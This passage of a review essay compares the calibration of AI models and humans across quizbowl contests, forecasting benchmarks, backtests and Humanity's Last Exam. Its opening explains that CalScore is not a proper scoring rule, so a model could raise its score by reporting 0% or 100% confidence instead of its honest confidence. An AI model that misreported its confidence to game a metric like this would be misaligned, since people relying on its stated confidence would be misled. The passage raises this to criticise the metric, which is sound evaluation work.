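CalScore is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can improve its score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model's guess has probability p of being right. Its expected credit for the clue, before the weight for human teams, is

$$p\,c - (1-p)\,c = (2p-1)\,c.$$

This is a straight line in c, so the best report is at one end of the scale. The model should claim 100% confidence if p is above 0.5 and 0% if it is below. At p = 0.6, an honest report of 60% earns an expected credit of 0.12, while a report of 100% earns 0.20. The slight bend in r could change the best report only when p is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

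A perfectly calibrated model can therefore get a poor CalScore. If it is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence, its average credit is negative even before the weighting, and its unadjusted error is about 0.56. If it always reported 0%, it would be underconfident by 30 points, but its error would fall to 0.5. Reporting 0% on everything would beat all six models in the table, the best of which has a CalScore of 0.588.

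The formula makes more sense if c is the probability that the model buzzes. The expected credit is then the expected score when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in AA-Omniscience. CalScore is therefore a reasonable way to score decisions about when to answer. But Sung and colleagues apply it to stated probabilities, and a model that is 60% confident is not making a mistake by reporting 60%.

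They also computed a second measure, CalScore2, which explicitly treats confidence as the probability of buzzing at each clue and estimates how often the model would buzz correctly before people do. It has the same problem, because the score is linear in the confidence reported at any one clue if the other reports stay fixed, so the best report is 0% or 100%.

### Whether the human adjustment shows that models are worse than people

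Every model's CalScore is higher than its unadjusted error. Sung and colleagues take this as evidence that models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. But the weights alone could produce the increase, because they reduce the credit for late clues, which models most often get right. In the Orwell example, the weights cut the credit for the only right answer from 0.90 to 0.09. The total fell by less than that because the weights also shrank the penalties for the wrong answers.

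With the same human shares as in the Orwell example, the adjustment raises the error of a model that is right and 100% confident at every clue from 0 to a CalScore of 0.20. It lowers the error of a model that is wrong and 100% confident at every clue from 1 to 0.80. Neither change depends on how well people judged their own knowledge, because the formula doesn't include it. If researchers scored a human team in the same way, its error would probably rise too, because people also get most of their right answers late.

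The largest increase is bigger than the printed formula allows. With token probabilities as its confidence, Llama 2 70B has an unadjusted error of 0.825 and a CalScore of 0.921. At most, the weights could remove all the credit for right answers and leave every penalty in full, which would raise the average error to 0.918. Sung and colleagues may have rescaled the weights to average 1. CalScore would then be an average that counts early clues more heavily, and any answerer that does worse on early clues would score worse.

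The paper's definition of h_t also differs from its description. Sung and colleagues describe 1 − h_t as the share of people who haven't yet answered correctly, but define h_t as correct human buzzes divided by all human buzzes so far. Suppose only one of ten teams has buzzed, and it was right. Under the description, h_t is 10% and the model's guess keeps 90% of its weight. Under the definition, h_t is 100% and the guess gets no weight, although nine teams haven't answered. The Orwell example fits the description better, because h_t rises steadily from 10% to 90%.

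The survey's evidence about when players and models buzzed doesn't depend on CalScore, so these problems leave it intact.

### Later tests and contests

Later work has reused the GRACE questions and repeated the contests, with models from 2025 or earlier. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of measuring confidence on GRACE and TrickMe. They grouped guesses by how much of the question the model had seen, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On GRACE, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 51 points when the model stated its confidence and 11 points when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated samples. For the 70B version, the gaps were 39 and 16 points. Models may therefore be much better calibrated on clue-by-clue questions when confidence is measured differently.

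Zhang and colleagues also proposed asking the model whether the clues so far are sufficient to establish the answer, instead of whether the answer is true. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the gap from 50 points to 24. Their results also suggest that clues do strengthen models' confidence. On a scale where 1 means that confidence rose with every clue and 0 means no trend, the same model scored between 0.43 and 0.54 on GRACE with all five methods.

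By 2025, people were playing alongside AI systems as well as against them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, which entrants had built from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. People got 20.0% of their buzzes wrong, and the agents got 29.4% wrong. That doesn't necessarily mean people were better calibrated, since the agents may have buzzed earlier, on harder clues. But teams could mute an AI teammate that buzzed badly, which probably kept some of the worst agents' mistakes out of the count.

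Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. One request to mute came after a question that opened by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a similar failure on a question about Clara Schumann, where people often waited while AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin.

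The tournaments also had bonus questions that were not a race to answer. Each team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, with confidence figures and explanations, and made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, against 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time. As in GRACE, the AI systems were more accurate than the people but gave unreliable signals about when to believe them. When teams relied on the confidence figures to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time, although they did this in 2.2% of such decisions.

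Part of the problem was that different builders' agents used the confidence scale differently. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Each agent's confidence might have predicted its own accuracy fairly well, but a team that chose the more confident answer would have got this question wrong. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the agents' confidence on a common scale.

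The 2026 contest, held in June according to TRAILS's *QANTA 2026*, added images to the clues. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes an entry that topped the AI leaderboard for these interruptible questions. It used GPT-4.1 mini and treated a wrong answer as losing half of what a right one earned, so the break-even confidence was again one third. Das and Provath nevertheless let it buzz only at a stated confidence of 90% or more, because its guesses below that level were often unstable. They also told it not to become confident based on an isolated number or measurement. It still buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those buzzes, so it was overconfident by at least 17 percentage points on those answers.

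## Professional forecasters and models on questions about the future

Questions about the future avoid a weakness of most quizzes, whose answers may have been in the model's training data. A model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. Question writers also can't pick questions that models get wrong, as GRACE's writers did, because nobody knows yet which forecasts are wrong.

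Forecasters also make a good human reference group because they have track records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock began collecting experts' probabilities and checking them against events. From 2011 he co-led a team in tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, and the team called roughly the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Superforecasters earn the title on one set of questions and then answer others, unlike GRACE's top teams, which the researchers picked using the same results they reported.

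### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses two kinds of questions. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events. Software generates the dataset questions from templates, using records such as share prices and economic statistics. The research group Epoch AI notes that models cannot have seen the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the models answer.

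The main score is the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight 100%. One minus the square root of the Brier score is consistent with this, and would convert answerer A's 0.21 to 54% and answerer B's 0.1515 to 61%. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entrant 75.8.

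In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least this much 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, but 0.14 is mild evidence that the DeepMind system is less accurate. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, and FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

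In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions. These suit models well because forecasters can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI considers this significant because market questions often need judgment about events with no close precedent.

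Market questions pose a different problem because forecasters can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they were given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None beat it by more than chance could explain, given how many entrants Dominus tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. An entrant could therefore do very well by repeating the price, and its forecasts would be as well calibrated as the market's even if it could not estimate the event's probability itself.

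The human scores also date from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions. They and the 2026 systems have not answered the same questions, so FRI has to estimate how they would compare. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but FRI itself says that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

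### FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval* describes a ranking of general models, tournaments for forecasting bots, and a comparison with professionals whom Metaculus picks for their forecasting records.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered a random 99 of these questions. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using only questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

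For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's score on a question is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals say 80% and the bots say 60%, the bots get −29 when the event happens and +69 when it doesn't. This is the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, times 100, so each team does best on average by reporting what it believes.

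Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
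| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is the one implied by Wilson's p-value, assuming about 100 questions. A score of −20.0 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, taking a geometric average over the questions. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 0.3% less.

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck. The two teams also began to agree much more on individual questions. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the gap on a question fell from about 42 points to 18.

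### What a gap of 0.26 points shows

The summer result has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 93.5% probability that they are equally good. The interval includes leads of up to about 6 points for either team, and Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784), so it doesn't show that the bots were still catching up.

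The summer data are very hard to reconcile with a lead for the professionals as large as the 20 points of mid-2025.

Parity between teams also does not mean parity between individuals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The best bots were still behind the best people, although luck affects differences between individuals more than differences between teams.

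### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the top ten's −0.26. The pattern was similar in spring, when the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond that size, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus' explanation is that each added bot helps less than the one before, and the benefit disappears once the added bots are much less skilled.

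The median makes this worse because it gives every bot equal weight. Suppose ten good bots give an event a 90% chance, while the other 264 are spread evenly around 70%. The team's forecast will be close to 70%, and if the event happens, the team will score about 25 points less than the ten would have alone.

Many of the extra bots also add little independent information because they share a model or a prompt. In spring, 65 entries were Metaculus' own bots, which all used the same prompt, and 11 of those ran DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools.

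### Equal scores, different calibration

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, combines calibration with discrimination, so two teams can get the same score without being equally well calibrated. If B had said 99.65% instead of 95% on its 60 confident answers, its logarithmic score would be almost identical to A's, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B would be overconfident by nearly 10 points on those answers.

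The spring results suggest that the two teams used probabilities differently. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team were equally likely to win any question, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

The pattern could arise if the professionals gave more extreme probabilities than the bots. Suppose the professionals put a set of events at 80% and the bots put them at 70%. If 70% of the events happen, the bots are calibrated. The professionals win seven questions in ten by 13 points each but lose the other three by 41 each, so the bots lead by about 3 points on average. If 80% happen, the professionals are calibrated and lead by about 3 points. The professionals' actual lead of 1.25 points doesn't show which team was better calibrated.

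Metaculus' spring report and FRI's July announcement give scores and rankings, but not the reliability diagrams that would help in assessing each team's calibration. The spring comparison's 63 yes-or-no questions are also too few for a useful diagram. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 63 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of roughly 12 points by chance, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 forecasts.

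The large-scale evidence on human forecasting is about crowds. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. This doesn't establish how well calibrated individual professionals are, because averaging forecasts changes their calibration.

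The evidence on bots is less formal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey recommended ways to avoid overconfidence but disagreed about whether to adjust a bot's probabilities after it produces them.

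### Forecasting systems and general models

Most of the leading entrants are specialised systems built on general models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

Metaculus tests general models more directly by giving each the same short prompt and some search results, then combining five forecasts. The best of these simple bots, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173 in spring 2026, whereas a simple bot won the tournament in early 2025. Better systems explain only part of this change, because nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered the survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

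Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good forecasting system is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

A forecasting system's calibration can differ from that of the model it uses. Even Metaculus' simple prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. In spring, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so this advice probably helped. The same model might give higher probabilities to a user who just asked whether something would happen.

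AI systems have also done well competing alongside people in the Metaculus Cup. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, now thinks they are close. But he compares Cup results to exhibition matches, which are less strict than a head-to-head contest.

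These results are all for ordinary forecasting questions. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

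### Tests that use past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 of its analyses, Metaculus says it doesn't accept backtests as conclusive evidence that bots match superforecasters, because many leak information about the outcome. Search tools can return articles written after the event. The model may also remember the outcome if it was published before the model's training data ends, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023.

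In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three common safeguards against this, using 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest rate decisions. A model first chose the correct value from a short list. In a separate prompt, it chose a value and marked it as known or guessed. Qian and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure.

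One safeguard against mistaking memory for foresight is to ask the model which facts it knows and test it only on the rest. GPT-5 got 76% of the 1,340 facts right, when guessing would give about 27%. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and the breakdown implies that it claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it was right on 75% of those from the period its knowledge covered and 33% of those from after it. Saying "I do not know" may be reasonable for someone who is only 75% sure, but a researcher who relied on those answers to choose questions would still mistake a lot of memory for foresight.

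Telling the model to answer as of an earlier date didn't work either. It cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When told it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it didn't know what Intel's share price would be at the end of January, then chose the correct $55.51 from four options.

The third safeguard, testing only on events after the developer's stated training cutoff, did better. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Testing it only on events after December 2023 would be safe but would exclude ten usable quarters. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends instead of relying on the stated cutoff.

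Leakage can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model always assigns 80% probability to its answers but is right on only 65% of new questions. If it has memorized the outcomes of 43% of the questions in a backtest and gets 65% of the rest right, its backtest accuracy will be 80%.

### When superforecasters are wrong

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and they can do worse on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 about topics such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

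Superforecasters have done worse than experts at predicting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Alexander cites another underestimate. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

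One such example proves little. Todd's evidence is stronger because so many forecasts were wrong in the same direction. But these errors are not independent, since anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will forecast too low on nearly every question about it. The errors show that superforecasters are a poor standard for calibration on AI progress, but they are much weaker evidence about superforecasters' calibration on elections or wars.

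## Why hard and hand-picked questions make answerers look overconfident

The choice of test questions affects how well calibrated an answerer looks. The same model can seem underconfident on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one, which is called the hard-easy effect. The writers of most tests, unlike people who write forecasting questions, can also check which questions a model gets wrong. If a test consists of questions that models got wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident.

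### Where the hard-easy effect comes from

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence follows difficulty only partly.

Suppose half the questions in a quiz are easy and half are hard, and an answerer gets 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones. It can tell which kind it is facing only four times out of five. When a question seems easy, its chance of being right is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. When a question seems hard, the chance is 58%. If the answerer states exactly these figures, it is perfectly calibrated. But researchers who know which questions are really easy will find this:

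| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77.2% | 90% | −12.8 points |
| Hard | 62.8% | 50% | +12.8 points |

Accuracy differs by 40 points between the two kinds of question, but confidence differs by only 14.4. In general, if confidence changes by k points for each point of accuracy, and the two are equal at an accuracy of m, then at accuracy a

$$\text{overconfidence} = (1-k)(m-a).$$

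Here k is 0.36 and m is 70%. The effect disappears only if k is 1.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favour this explanation for both people and models. If it is correct, a hard-easy effect isn't necessarily a fault, since the answerer in the example makes the best possible use of what it can see. The effect is a fault if the answerer could have seen how hard each question was.

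### Eleven models and six kinds of question

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The results varied a lot between the sets. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
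|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (ages at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still 9 points. The gap depends on the mix of question sets, and with only SciQ and the SAT passages, the models would have been underconfident on average.

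Difficulty also depends on who is answering. OpenAI's o3 got 97% of the 86 logic puzzles right and GPT-4o got 36%, but their average confidence was similar, at 82% and 86%. So o3 was underconfident by 15 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50.

### LifeEval

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. In a typical question, the answerer is told that an American man has lived to at least 25, then guesses his age at death and estimates how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a wider margin makes the question easier.

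US government life tables give the true probability that each guess is close enough. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where S_i is the chance that a person of that sex and current age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare confidence with a known probability instead of waiting to see who dies when, which removes luck from the accuracy figure. The margin is also stated in the question, so the model can see what makes it hard. A calibrated model that knew roughly how long people live would show almost no hard-easy effect.

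The models showed a large hard-easy effect. At the 1-year margin, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two margins and confidence rose by only 46, so k, the ratio of the rise in confidence to the rise in probability, was about 0.56.

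The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than in the six ordinary chat models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
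| Added overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups chose ages almost as well as anyone could. But they differed in how well they judged their chances of being right. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, with an average confidence of 80% that barely changed with the margin.

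Rounding confidence to the nearest 5% explains little of chat models' calibration error, because it changes each figure by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, rounded 98.8% of its figures, yet its calibration error was only 6.3 points.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. When Michael and colleagues used a model to check the answers, it found clear signs of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's. But it found almost none in the answers of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which both had lower calibration errors than any chat model. The hard-easy effect also remained among answers with no such signs. But the chat models included older and smaller ones, such as Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

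### Are models more like experts or beginners?

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that models' confidence responds less to difficulty than people's does. It compared three models from 2024 with results for people that the psychologists Moore and Healy published in 2008. The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% on high-school biology to 29% on expert physics, but its confidence stayed at around 85%, so its calibration error rose from 2 points to 56. The comparison with people is indirect because Moore and Healy's questions were not available and the models answered different ones.

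The same researchers then asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, this cut the calibration error from 33 points to 14 for Claude and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's column of averages swaps these two models' figures.) But on college biology, where Claude got 89% right, its error rose from 4 points to 17 because it had become underconfident. Much of Claude's improvement therefore came from lower confidence overall, whereas GPT-4o's confidence also followed difficulty more closely. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman raised or lowered its confidence but had little effect on its accuracy.

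*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) compares weak models to overconfident beginners. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that people who are bad at something overestimate themselves the most. Ghosh and Panday gave four models 6,000 questions each. Kimi K2 averaged 96% confidence but was right 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four, averaged 99.5% confidence and was right 81% of the time.

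This is weak evidence for a Dunning-Kruger effect. All four models averaged between 86% and 99.5% confidence, so the least accurate one was almost bound to be the most overconfident, whatever it knew about its own ability. Kimi's accuracy also looks like the result of a scoring fault, because it got 6.6% on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%. Ghosh and Panday also report a standard deviation of 41 around Claude Haiku 4.5's average confidence of 86, but the largest possible with that average on a scale from 0 to 100 is about 35. Without Kimi, the pattern disappears, since Haiku was the best calibrated of the other three but only second in accuracy.

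### What happens when someone picks the errors

If researchers choose a subject because it is advanced, a model that recognizes the difficulty can lower its confidence and stay calibrated. But if they choose questions because the model got them wrong, recognizing difficulty can't keep it calibrated on those questions.

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. To make the test harder, researchers keep all 200 questions it missed and only 200 of those it got right. The model's confidence on these 400 questions is still 80%, but its accuracy is 50%, so it looks overconfident by 30 points even though the model hasn't changed.

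If the model's original accuracy is p and the researchers keep a share s of its right answers, its accuracy on the new test is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + 1 - p}.$$

When s is zero, accuracy is also zero, so the model's apparent overconfidence equals its average confidence. The test would then not measure how often the model is right when its confidence is 80%.

These figures are for a model that gives the same answers when researchers test it again. If its answers vary from run to run, it will correctly answer some of the questions it missed the first time, which makes the bias smaller.

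The bias also affects models that the researchers didn't use to choose questions. A second model, also calibrated at 80%, might correctly answer 90% of the questions the first model got right but only 40% of those it got wrong, because the two models share some gaps. On the 400 selected questions, the second model would be right 65% of the time, so it would look overconfident by 15 points. Only a model whose errors were unrelated to the first model's would be unaffected.

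### The same argument about people

Psychologists had this argument about human overconfidence in the 1990s. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed that people answer general-knowledge questions using cues that usually work. For example, Rome is further north than New York, but people might choose New York because it has colder winters and colder places tend to be further north. Someone who is 80% confident in answers based on this cue may be well calibrated about pairs of cities in general. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so the cue fails more often in a quiz and the person looks overconfident.

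To test this, they compared a set of ordinary general-knowledge questions with questions about which of two German cities was larger, using a random sample of large cities. People got about 53% of the general-knowledge questions right with an average confidence of 67%. On the cities, they got about 72% right with 71% confidence, so their overconfidence disappeared. In *The Overconfidence Phenomenon as a Consequence of Informal Experimenter-Guided Selection of Almanac Items* (1994), Juslin similarly found that questions people had picked as good tests of knowledge produced overconfidence, while randomly drawn ones produced little or none.

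But the questions about German cities were also easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could explain the result without any trick questions. Griffin and Tversky made this case in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), using randomly chosen pairs of American states. People were still overconfident when judging which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. They were right only about half the time, but their average confidence was about 66%.

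Later work supported parts of both views. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed more than a hundred sets of results in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000). Average overconfidence was about 9 percentage points on selected questions and close to zero on representative ones, and the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of question did not fully explain this gap. In *Overconfidence* (1999), Klayman, Soll and colleagues sampled questions at random from many topics. They found little overall overconfidence on two-option questions, although it varied by topic. But people were strongly overconfident when they gave a range they were, say, 90% sure contained the answer.

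Question selection therefore seems to explain much of the overconfidence in two-option trivia, the source of most laboratory evidence on people. It doesn't explain why people give ranges that are too narrow, or why they are overconfident about particular subjects even when the questions are chosen at random.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known AI test that selects questions models get wrong is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Before contributors could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice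 question passed only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed, and human reviewers then chose the best.

HLE reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than a simple average would. At launch, the errors were between 83 and 89 points for the four main models used in the filter, and between 73 and 87 points for four models not used in it, including Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1. Because accuracy was between 3% and 13%, these errors mostly reflect how confident the models were. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, but argue that models should recognize when they can't answer such questions.

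The counts from the filter suggest that this criticism is partly fair. If essentially every model failed on 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, each model failed on at least about 19% of them. A calibrated model would therefore have averaged at most 81% confidence over all the attempts, and no more than that on the ones it got wrong. GPT-4o's error of 89 points implies an average confidence near 90% on the final set, so it was probably overconfident even before the filter. This is only a rough check, because contributors could try several versions of a question and the grading instructions treat an answer with no stated confidence as 100% confident.

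Newer models do better. The table shows recent results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with GPT-4o's launch result for comparison. The last column is the calibration error a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Most accurate on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
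| Second most accurate | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

Much of the improvement since launch comes from accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but it is still close to what Gemini would get if it claimed certainty in every answer. The second most accurate model gets almost the same share right with an error of 20 points. Both models answered the same questions, and neither was used to filter them, so the 31-point difference is good evidence that the second model states its confidence much more sensibly than Gemini.

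The filter is also losing its effect as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026.

Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that either can occur without the other. A model that always gave false answers with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, and one that always gave correct answers with 0% confidence would have the highest calibration error possible.

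### Mistakes in the answer key

A filter that keeps questions models get wrong will also keep questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. The filter keeps the 194 questions the model got wrong and, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the question writers, all 30 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%, and a confident right answer to any of them counts as a confident error.

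Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of HLE's public questions. They had not required reviewers to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. After launch, they paid people to report errors and had students solve a sample of the questions.

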